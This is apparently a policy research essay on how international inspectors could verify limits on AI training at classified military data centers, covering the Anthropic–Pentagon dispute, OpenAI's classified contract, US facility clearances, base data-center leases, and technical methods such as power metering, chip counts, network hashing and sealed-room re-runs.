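The California judge found the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". The appeals court in Washington was much more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil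 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judges who reason this way would probably also accept a Pentagon finding that a data center was too sensitive for visitors.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13, 2026, to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. At the start of December, Anthropic had won in California but was still shut out of the Pentagon's systems.

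The Pentagon ordered its offices on March 6 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2. On September 10, Emil Michael, a senior official, said about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, a system for analyzing intelligence built by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Palantir's technology chief said in October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). According to Scientific American, any replacement has to pass strict security reviews before it reaches a classified system, which helps explain the delay.

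The dispute also showed that a supplier may know little about how its model is used. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth had announced the ban. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Inspectors who relied on a company for information about a classified deployment could therefore miss important uses of the model.

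The government's lawyers told the California court that the designation would not stop defense contractors from using Claude in their work for other customers, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This was far narrower than Hegseth's order to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. By taking this position, the government also acknowledged that a company's defense work can be kept separate from its other work, which an inspection agreement would require.

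### What OpenAI promised and what the contract papers show

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on February 27, one day after Anthropic's refusal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's account of the deal, sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The military would reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI could run its own safety software, including classifiers (smaller programs that look for prohibited uses). OpenAI claimed this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines.

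The papers that The Intercept obtained include an amendment dated the same day. They confirm parts of OpenAI's account, but outsiders still cannot check its central claim.

| OpenAI's account | The released papers |
|---|---|
| The company can verify that the military respects its limits | One section has the title "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text |
| OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government | The amendment provides for company engineers to work with the military, including at combatant commands |
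| The military gets no model without safety training | One document asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates", but both parties call it a draft |

The "minimal refusal rates" clause matters because a model that rarely refuses would be quite different from the one the public uses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a separate paper signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of the contract with the same contract number as the version containing the clause. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and never agreed to it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. A Pentagon spokesman eventually said that the phrase was not in any current contract with OpenAI, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”*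 (2026).

The public evidence does not settle the dispute. The spokesman's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it does not cover what an earlier contract contained. The Intercept had asked the government to exclude drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as one. But the disputed version predates the February 27 agreement by three weeks, so even if the clause was signed, it might no longer have applied.

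OpenAI's description of its limits is somewhat stronger than the contract language it published. Its red line rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The clause it quotes bars the model from independently directing them only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The quoted text supports this by giving the date of the main directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023. OpenAI also says such weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the agreement does not allow.

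On March 2 OpenAI announced additional wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, a party outside the government can run monitoring software on a classified network and have its own staff see the results, which would be a useful precedent for inspection. But those staff work for the supplier and hold American clearances, so they could not report what they saw to a foreign government or the public. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on AI companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest.

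Trump's accord on AI commits companies including OpenAI and Google to outside audits. The papers that The Intercept received about Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements have no oversight section like OpenAI's. This does not prove that Google and xAI have no such arrangements, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

### The agreements with eight companies

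In May 2026 the War Department announced that SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy AI on its classified networks. The list includes cloud providers and a chipmaker as well as model developers, so one classified service may depend on several companies, each of which knows only part of how it works.

The agreements cover networks that the Pentagon calls Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, while Level 7 is the usual label for more sensitive networks. The announcement does not give the location of the computers. The impact level does not indicate it either, because a classified network can connect machines on a base, in a government building and in a secure part of a commercial data center.

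The Pentagon also offers commercial models on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used within five months of its launch. A single developer may therefore have one copy of a model for the public, another for soldiers doing routine paperwork, and a third on a secret network. An inspector could examine the public copy without learning anything secret, but would need a different kind of permission to get access to the third.

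### What makes a site classified

A facility clearance is a US government decision that a company site may access classified information. A company can get one only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a contract that requires the access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most contractors, examines who owns the company and whether foreigners could influence it. The company's senior managers also need personal clearances.

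Many cleared companies store no classified material, and their employees do the classified work at a government site. A company needs approval beyond its clearance to store such material on its own premises, and another approval to process it on its computers. For each classified contract, the government completes a security form, DD Form 254, that specifies the classification level of the information and where the company's staff may handle it.

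The most closely guarded intelligence work takes place in a "sensitive compartmented information facility", or SCIF. Before a space can be used as a SCIF, an intelligence agency must check its walls, doors, alarms and protection against eavesdropping, and accredit it. People leave their phones outside. A SCIF may be a whole building or a single room in an ordinary office block.

American rules allow some foreigners into cleared sites. If a visit involves classified information, the visitor's government normally sends a request through its embassy, and American officials decide what information the visitor may receive. A visitor without a clearance can sometimes enter a secure room with an escort, once staff have put away or covered all classified material. Showing a foreigner unclassified technical data about military equipment may require an export license.

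Chinese officials could expect to see little under these ordinary procedures, because American law severely restricts military exports to China, including technical data. An AI agreement would have to create special rights for them, as the INF Treaty did for Soviet inspectors.

### Four situations that people confuse

Newspapers may describe a company, a model, a building and a cluster of chips as "classified", but each closes something different to inspectors.

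| Situation | What becomes closed | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|
| A company has a classified contract | Secret contract terms and the information the company receives | Its other offices, data centers and products |
| The military runs a copy of a commercial model | That copy, its logs and the questions users ask it | The original model and the chips that trained it |
| A company's building has a facility clearance | Any rooms and computers that hold classified information | The rest of the building |
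| One cluster does commercial and classified training | The classified work, and possibly all the shared equipment | The number of chips, the power supply and separately recorded commercial work |

Of these arrangements, a contract has the least effect on which sites inspectors could visit. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does not make the data center behind ChatGPT a military site. If the United States accepted an inspection agreement covering commercial AI training, the contract alone would not be a good reason for OpenAI to keep inspectors out of that data center.

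Copying a commercial model's weights to a classified network does not change how much computing was used to train the model, and the developer could still show inspectors that figure. If the military trained its copy further on secret data, the new weights would probably be classified, since a model can sometimes reproduce what it has learned. Inspectors checking a limit on total training would then have the developer's record of the original training but would have to trust the government about the rest.

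How much a facility clearance limits inspection depends on the layout of the building. A company with one accredited room in a large data center could close that room to inspectors and still show them the main halls. If every hall held classified equipment, inspectors could see little more than the lobby and the outside walls. A treaty could require the company to keep classified work in a marked area, so that it could not close the entire building to protect one room.

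A cluster shared between secret and other work is the hardest to inspect. The operator could reserve some chips for secret work and put them on a separate network, or use all the chips for both kinds of work at different times and clear the memory in between. Security officials have long allowed the second method, called "periods processing", on ordinary computers. It would be cheaper because no chips would stand idle, but inspectors would have gaps in the record of every chip.

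Even if only a small share of a cluster's work is closed to inspectors, that share could hide a lot of training. Suppose, using round, invented figures, that a cluster has 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day in total. If 30 percent of the cluster's time is classified, about 10²⁴ operations a day are hidden. The hidden work would reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for the most powerful models, in about ten days. Inspectors could know the exact number of chips and see 70 percent of the work, yet still miss the training of a model that the agreement was meant to limit.

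### How the Pentagon prepared contractors for inspectors

Cleared companies have dealt with foreign inspectors before. In the early 1990s the Pentagon created the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP), which helped contractors and military sites prepare for inspections. The American inspection agency ran the program until 1998, when a larger body, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, took over.

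Its specialists visited a site and looked for secrets that a foreign inspector could learn from a document on a desk, a label on a crate or an unusual piece of equipment. They advised the managers on what to move, cover or switch off, and taught staff what inspectors had a right to see under START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and other agreements. The managers could then protect secrets unrelated to the agreements without closing more of the site than necessary, much as Cooper had recommended after the British trials.

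This help would have had little purpose if a clearance alone had kept inspectors out. The Soviet post at the Hercules plant in Utah is stronger evidence, because the plant was still making rocket motors for the American military. In both cases the government decided that a treaty would let foreigners into sites that did defense work, then tried to limit what they could learn there.

DTIRP cannot show how much access inspectors would have had to a secret site in a dispute. No challenge inspection has tested its preparations, and since 1998 the President has had the legal power to deny such an inspection. Its methods also suited factories better than data centers, where covering the computers would hide what inspectors had come to check.

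### Leases at Fort Bliss and Dugway

Data centers on military bases sit inside a boundary that commercial sites lack. A July 2025 executive order told the armed forces to find suitable land on their bases and lease it to data center developers. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* reports that the military has since identified at least a dozen bases. Most of the projects are still proposals, but two have become deals. One is at Fort Bliss, where Carlyle has leased land, and the other is presumably at Dugway, since the Army had chosen a developer there in March.

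A lease does not make a data center classified. The owner could serve ordinary customers from it without any clearance, although the Army expects a share of the capacity at both sites. If the Army used that share for secret work, part of the center would need the approvals and secure areas described above. Until then, the main obstacle to inspection would be the base commander's control over who enters the base.

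A data center's location on a base could matter as much for inspection as its legal status. A resident who opposes the Fort Bliss project complained to In These Times that the Army was putting the data center far from its own soldiers. That distance is bad for the neighbors but could make inspection easier. If a center is near the boundary and has its own entrance, inspectors can come and go without passing barracks or weapons. Dugway looks less promising because the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons there. Visitors could come close to secrets unrelated to AI, the danger Coe and Vaynman associate with colocated activities.

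### The nine bases offered in November

In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for power plants and data centers at nine more bases: Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Pine Bluff Arsenal, Blue Grass Army Depot, Tooele Army Depot and Sierra Army Depot. Cook reports that companies have until January 18, 2027, to respond. The Army prefers proposals that include both, and will consider a power plant alone but not a data center alone.

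Three of these places have already had international inspectors. The United States kept its declared chemical weapons at nine sites, and the OPCW checked the stocks and monitored their destruction under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Base | Chemical agent once stored there | Year destruction ended |
|---|---|---|
| Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas | About 3,850 tons | 2010 |
| Tooele Army Depot, Utah | About 13,600 tons | 2012 |
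| Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky | About 520 tons | 2023 |

The Utah stockpile was in what had been the southern part of Tooele. The Army ran that area as a separate installation, Deseret Chemical Depot, while inspectors worked there, and later returned it to Tooele. The other six bases on offer held none of the declared stockpile.

Inspectors stayed for long periods while the destruction plants were operating. At Blue Grass they monitored the work until July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. The depot also stores conventional ammunition, but the chemical weapons were in their own fenced area, so the Army could admit foreign inspectors for years without opening every bunker on the base.

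A data center at Blue Grass could have a similar fence and its own gate, but the comparison does not extend to inspections inside the building. The United States had declared the chemical weapons and wanted the world to see that it was destroying them, so the inspectors and their hosts had largely the same aim. The Army would want to keep the work inside a military data center both running and secret.

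The power plants could make the separation harder. Cook notes that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to operate independently for at least three months. A base that relied on the data center's power plant in an emergency would have good reason to keep inspectors out of the plant. Separate power lines would reduce the problem, as would an agreement letting inspectors read the data center's electricity meter but not tour the plant.

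The Army has not yet chosen developers for these nine bases, so it could still write such details into the leases. Changing the leases later would be harder, since they run for 25 years. Some researchers would go further and keep AI data centers off military sites altogether.

### Comparable arrangements in China

China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies, universities and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are supposed to share technology. It has had computing centers with both civilian and military connections since before the Pentagon began buying frontier AI. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which went to national supercomputing centers in Tianjin and Guangzhou that serve civilian users.

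In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the university and three of these centers because it believed that their machines supported work on nuclear explosives. In 2021 it restricted exports to four more national supercomputing centers, which it linked to the Chinese military. These are accusations by a rival government, and the public evidence does not show how much of any center's time went to military work. If the accusations are correct, military and civilian users shared these clusters outside any base, and an inspector could not assume that the work in a civilian building was civilian.

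The PLA has also sought systems based on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of models whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Any military, including the American one, can put a copy of such a model on its own secret network without a contract like OpenAI's and without telling the developer. The developer's records would therefore not show outsiders that the copy existed.

Procurement notices and public policies show that the PLA wants AI and buys some of it from civilian suppliers, but they usually do not show which buildings run the models or whether the same chips serve other customers. Much more is public about the American arrangements, including the acreage at Fort Bliss and the names of the eight companies. A news site could also sue the Pentagon for its contracts and win the release of hundreds of pages, which no Chinese news site could do with the PLA.

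This difference could affect what each country is willing to open to inspectors. Chinese leaders might decide, as Soviet leaders did in 1955, that they had more to lose from openness than the Americans did, especially if inspectors could find out which civilian sites worked for the military. American officials might demand more access in China than they offered at home, arguing that so much about their own sites was already public.

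## How a classified data center could be checked without exposing its secrets

Inspectors checking a limit on AI training need to know how many chips a data center has, how much computing those chips did and whether they trained a large model. Inspectors do not need to read the military's questions to its models or copy the weights. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect the necessary information without exposing the questions or the weights.

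Nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. That is true of a model's behavior, but inspectors checking a limit on computing can count chips and measure electricity.

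*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorted ten methods by whether they need little or no access, the host's approval, or special rules for hardware. The table below is ordered roughly from least to most access.

| Method | What the host must allow | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Usable now |
| Meter on the building's power supply | One sensor at the edge of the site | Meters exist, but tests of the analysis used simulated data |
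| Chip counts, cameras and seals | Visits to the computer halls | Usable now |
| Current probes on chips | Sensors inside the servers | Works on a single chip |
| Monitoring of network links | A device on every outside cable | Parts are on sale; the full device is a design |
| Re-running recorded work | A sealed room that handles samples of secret data | Parts work on small models; the full system is a draft |

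Estimates vary on how soon the later methods could be ready. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that hosts could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews with staff could start sooner, but at a classified site the host government would have to authorize its employees to talk.

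### Satellites and power meters

Satellite photographs of a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines give a rough upper limit on the number of chips inside. For example, assuming each chip and its share of the cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, a 140-megawatt supply could run about 100,000 chips. The photographs would not show what those chips were doing, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that secret data centers may be hard to detect, and they prefer tracking chips from the factory onward.

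Electricity use can also indicate whether a data center is training a model or answering users. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. When a model is answering users, power use has no such steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

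Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that operators had made no attempt to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. Against the most effective disguise the researchers found, the program still caught at least 87 percent of runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. But the power readings came from a computer model of a data center, so the method still needs a trial at a real one. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm.

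A meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy needed for each operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives the most hidden work that even a perfect meter could miss. As long as the machine has enough spare capacity, the limit is

**(uncertainty about energy for declared work + uncertainty about overhead) / least energy per hidden operation.**

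Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 declared operations could have used between 800 and 1,000 units of energy, and cooling and other overhead between 200 and 250. These ranges are 200 and 50 units wide, so up to 250 units could have gone to undeclared work. If a hidden operation needs at least half a unit, the host could have carried out up to 500 of them, half as many as it declared.

Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave a worst case of 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so a meter alone could rule out very little. With further checks, including re-running the declared work under known conditions, the worst case fell to 0.059 times declared capacity.

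### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in. The cameras would show whether declared chips left the building. Managed access would not prevent the count, because inspectors can count servers with the screens switched off. A cluster of 100,000 chips, at eight per server, has 12,500 servers. Inspectors could count them all and open a random selection, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk could choose canisters to open.

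Seals would save inspectors from repeating the count. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* treats seals as helpful but insufficient against a capable government, so cameras, sensors or guards would also have to monitor the equipment. Chips could instead report their own locations to servers around the world. This would require fewer visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

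A probe on a chip's power cable can show what kind of work the chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports a test on one NVIDIA H200 chip, using 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. The method distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

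Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of banned work. It records the chip's current during permitted work, then flags any current that differs. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recordings, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The test used one chip and a very small model. It also showed that the monitor depends heavily on the first recording. If the chip is secretly training during it, the monitor can miss later training without giving any warning, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. On a classified cluster, the host might want to run harmless software in place of the secret software while inspectors watched. But permitted work missing from the recording can set off alarms later, so the substitute might not be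 good enough.

### Monitoring the network links

A hidden workload is of little use to its owner until the results leave the data center, so inspectors could monitor the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed for every link between a data center and the outside world. It computes *hashes* of the traffic, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal the contents. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the host keeps the traffic in case they later ask for a sample.

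Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibers, gives the host a copy of everything the device sends to the inspecting side. The host can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sent only those. When the device needs random numbers, both sides help generate them, so neither can use them to carry a secret message.

Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they had not tested the design in hardware when they published it. The device cannot stop a hidden workload from running, and it works only if data have no other way out of the building.

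Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction that requires no access to the host's software. The host would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could still carry text answers easily, but training a large model across many groups would be inefficient because the chips would have to exchange far more data between groups.

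This would suit a military cluster that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes such centers for national security work, with one-way links to protect the model weights, and says they can be built with proven technology. RAND's aim is to prevent theft, but a building with few, tightly controlled connections would also be easier to inspect.

### Re-running part of the work

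Hashes can show that the host has not changed its records since it made them. To find out whether the records were true to begin with, someone has to rerun some of the work. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data center that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Cankaya's working draft replaces that data center with at least three small clusters in a sealed room at the host's own site. The host trusts one, the inspecting state another, and a third party a third. A result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree.

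The check has these steps:

1. While the data center is working, network taps hash everything that enters or leaves it. Both sides store the hashes. The host keeps the data and a list of what they were, such as answers to users or file transfers.
2. Later, the inspecting side picks hashes at random and sends its choices into the sealed room through a one-way link.
3. The host supplies the data behind those hashes, along with the model and settings it says it used. Each cluster recomputes the hashes. If data are missing or do not match, the host fails the check.
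4. Each cluster runs the declared work again and compares the result with the original.
5. Software checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether it was training and whether the model was on an approved list.
6. If everything is in order, the inspectors learn only which hashes passed. Otherwise, they may also learn which hashes belong to the suspicious data.

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random. If each check of a false record exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is

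**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.**

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a host that falsified 1 percent of its records. They need about 3,000 checks for the same chance if it falsified 0.1 percent. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data center.

Until recently, rounding was an obstacle to step 4. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two runs of a model might therefore give different results even if the host was honest. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that the results match exactly if the checker knows the type of chip, the software versions, the weights, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. Only this last number changes from moment to moment, and the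 host can log it with little overhead.

Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip, so the sealed room would not need identical hardware. The program ran a small model with four billion parameters and is not yet efficient. Some software for compressed models was still unpredictable, so the host would have to avoid it. The experiments covered inference but not training, which matters more for a limit on training runs.

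How much has to be examined in the sealed room depends on the rule. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every run of a model, because the total amount of computing reveals little about whether a host is using an approved model for a banned purpose. That is true, but it is also a reason for governments to start with a limit on training, because inspectors could check for large training runs without asking which military missions a model served.

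### Cryptographic proofs and one-word answers

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the host prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. If such proofs became practical, inspectors' machines would not have to handle the host's secrets. Lawfare contrasts such techniques with older arms control, in which people had to look at sensitive objects such as nuclear weapons systems.

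These proofs are slow but may be practical for checking random samples. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take about 670 hours on one chip, or less than seven hours on 100 chips. Larger models would take longer. The proofs also use simplified arithmetic that does not exactly match the rounding on real chips, and they normally reveal the model's basic design.

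*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines checks that depend on an outside judgment or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test, and points to limits on how quickly anyone can verify the results. Deciding whether a military model counts as a banned weapon would probably require this kind of judgment, while adding up the operations used to train it would not.

An AI system could make some of these judgments without showing anyone the evidence. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a prototype in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron tested the prototype on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private, and the auditor could distinguish code that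 matched a paper from code that did not.

Eighty bits are far too few to reconstruct a model's weights, but even one bit can reveal a serious secret, such as whether a base is tracking a particular country's submarines. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the number of answers.

Rowstron's auditor runs in an *enclave*, a protected part of a chip that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that this proof depends on secret numbers the manufacturer puts into each chip, and is worthless if they leak. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that the US government could not obtain these numbers from an American chipmaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that enclaves on AI chips still need research before regulators or treaty inspectors could rely on them.

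### A challenge inspection of a military cluster

Suppose two governments ban undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's system of challenge inspections, with its delay of up to five days. One government suspects the other of carrying out a banned run on a 100,000-chip cluster at an army base.

The host would struggle to remove 12,500 servers and a set of power lines unnoticed in that time. But it could delete files immediately, and deletion leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample. A shorter deadline would help only a little. *Article X*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would require access within 24 hours and let officials inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Those checks might stop someone from carrying out a disk, but the host could still erase it.

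The host therefore has to commit to its records before anyone becomes suspicious. Suppose the agreement requires it to send hashes to an international agency as the work takes place, and to keep the underlying data for 90 days. The inspection could then go like this:

1. Outside, the inspectors compare the power lines with the declared size of the cluster and read a meter that they sealed on an earlier visit.
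2. In the halls, with the screens off, they count the servers and open a few at random.
3. They confirm that every outside cable passes through a network tap.
4. They choose records using random numbers that both sides helped to generate, and the host feeds the matching data into the sealed room.
5. The machines in the room report whether each record passed.

If the cluster can perform at most 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, it can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. A banned run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 32 percent of that capacity. If the records cover all of the chips' time equally, about the same share of them would have to be false to hide it. Ten random checks would then have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one false record, which is much better than the odds New START inspectors had of finding a few extra warheads.

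These odds hold only if inspectors can recognize every false record and the sealed room can check classified work. If the host could keep 30 percent of the cluster's time entirely secret, it could perform 3.8 × 10²⁶ hidden operations in a year, nearly four times the limit. A cap on total secret computing would therefore be safer than a percentage cap.

If the host had deleted a record, the inspectors could prove that it was missing because the agency would still have its hash. This would show that the host had broken its duty to keep records, but it would not prove that a secret training run had taken place. Disks also fail, so the agreement would have to specify how many missing records count as a violation.

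A cluster that the host had never declared would have no hashes. Inspectors could estimate how much training it could have done, but probably not what it did, so the agreement would have to make owning a large undeclared cluster a violation in itself.

Unlike the chemical treaty, *Article X* would require a majority of the council to approve each challenge inspection. It would normally allow no more than 20 a year in any one country.

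Finding qualified inspectors could also be difficult. According to AMC Insights (2026), inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This is another reason to automate most of the checking.

### What the host can hide

The host could not simply cover all the computers, so it would have to choose what to protect.

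| Information | Can the host hide it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users' questions and intelligence data | Yes | Only machines in the sealed room read the samples |
| Model weights | Yes | They stay on site, and inspectors receive at most a hash |
| Mission software | Mostly | Inspectors need not see it, but the sealed room must run any part they sample |
| Number and type of chips | No | They determine how much training is possible |
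| Power use | No | Inspectors compare it with the declared work |
| When the chips were busy | No | Inspectors have to account for the chips' time |

The host could reduce the harm from information it has to reveal by delaying some of it. Inspectors checking a 90-day period do not need to know immediately that a cluster was busy last night, so the host could provide detailed timing weeks later, when it might have less military value. However, the host has to send the hashes promptly, because otherwise it could rewrite its records before sending them.

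After a check, the host would want proof that the inspecting state's machine had kept nothing. One method is to fill the machine's memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it. If the random data fill all the space, no old data can remain. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. The same method could clear a shared cluster when it switches between classified and inspected work, though experiments are at an early stage.

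### Leaks and distrust

Compliance data can reveal when a military is preparing to act, even if inspectors never see a secret file. A cluster that normally slows down at night might run at full power before an operation. The number of hashes could also reveal this, since a busy network produces more of them. The host could add filler traffic to keep the number steady, but inspectors would need to be able to check the filler as well.

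More precise sensors give inspectors more assurance but can also reveal more secrets. The probe in Kimpson's test took about 200,000 readings a second, while a building's meter could detect training with only two readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues note that researchers have worked out the design of AI models from the magnetic signals of the chips running them. A host might therefore accept a meter outside the building but refuse probes on its servers. One compromise would be to analyze the readings on site and send out only an alarm.

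The host would also have to let its rival's equipment into the building. New START let the host examine inspectors' equipment, such as measuring tapes, but a modern processor is much harder to examine. Cankaya points out that researchers have sabotaged chips during manufacture in ways almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

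CIVET, one of the systems built to limit what inspectors could learn, analyzed radiation from a nuclear warhead and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed. Cankaya's sealed room uses the same principle, but each side relies on its own processors. The two sides have to jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters and one-way links.

A machine in the sealed room could still be rigged to leak information by giving results that differ from the others', since each mismatch could send one bit to its owner. Cankaya proposes an investigation if faults exceed a limit agreed by the two sides. That limit would have to be very low, because the room handles model weights and secret data, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

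American and Chinese officials would probably each be reluctant to allow the other country's computer into a room that handled classified data. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and tests in which experts try to break the equipment. Running these at an unclassified data center would let security officials measure leaks before any military secrets were at risk.

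## Whether a government AI project would be harder to inspect, 2024 to 2026

A government AI project is one in which a state would own or direct the development of frontier AI instead of buying access from companies. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Two years later, private companies still build the leading American models.

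Researchers who study verification often assume that governments will become more involved in AI. Scher and Thiergart expect states to take part in major future AI projects and, if they want to cheat, to spend billions of dollars evading inspectors. Much of the debate over a single US project is about speed, safety and theft, so it often bears on inspection only indirectly.

### Fewer sites and a single owner

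A government project could give inspectors fewer places to visit. Scher and Thiergart think moving a country's AI chips into fewer facilities would make verification easier, because fewer buildings would need monitoring and strong security. With 20 visits a year, inspectors could go to each of ten sites twice, but if there were 100 sites, they could reach only 20 of them.

However, Scher and Thiergart write that the benefit comes mainly from where the chips are, not from who owns or uses them. Companies could keep their chips and house them in a few licensed buildings. The chips are already fairly concentrated. Rodriguez and Cox write, in a summary of a proposal called Plan A, that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. Merging the laboratories would also have a drawback, because an inspector could learn more from one visit to a country's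 only frontier site than from one visit to one of several competitors.

Government ownership would make more difference to who can grant access. Officials could open a government-owned site without a warrant or a private owner's consent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the US government can act so decisively. He notes that Congress controls legislation and spending, courts rule on property claims, agencies have overlapping powers, and states influence energy and construction. Government ownership would settle most of the property claims but leave the agencies in place. Objections from such agencies contributed to the US government's retreat from its own inspection proposal in 1987.

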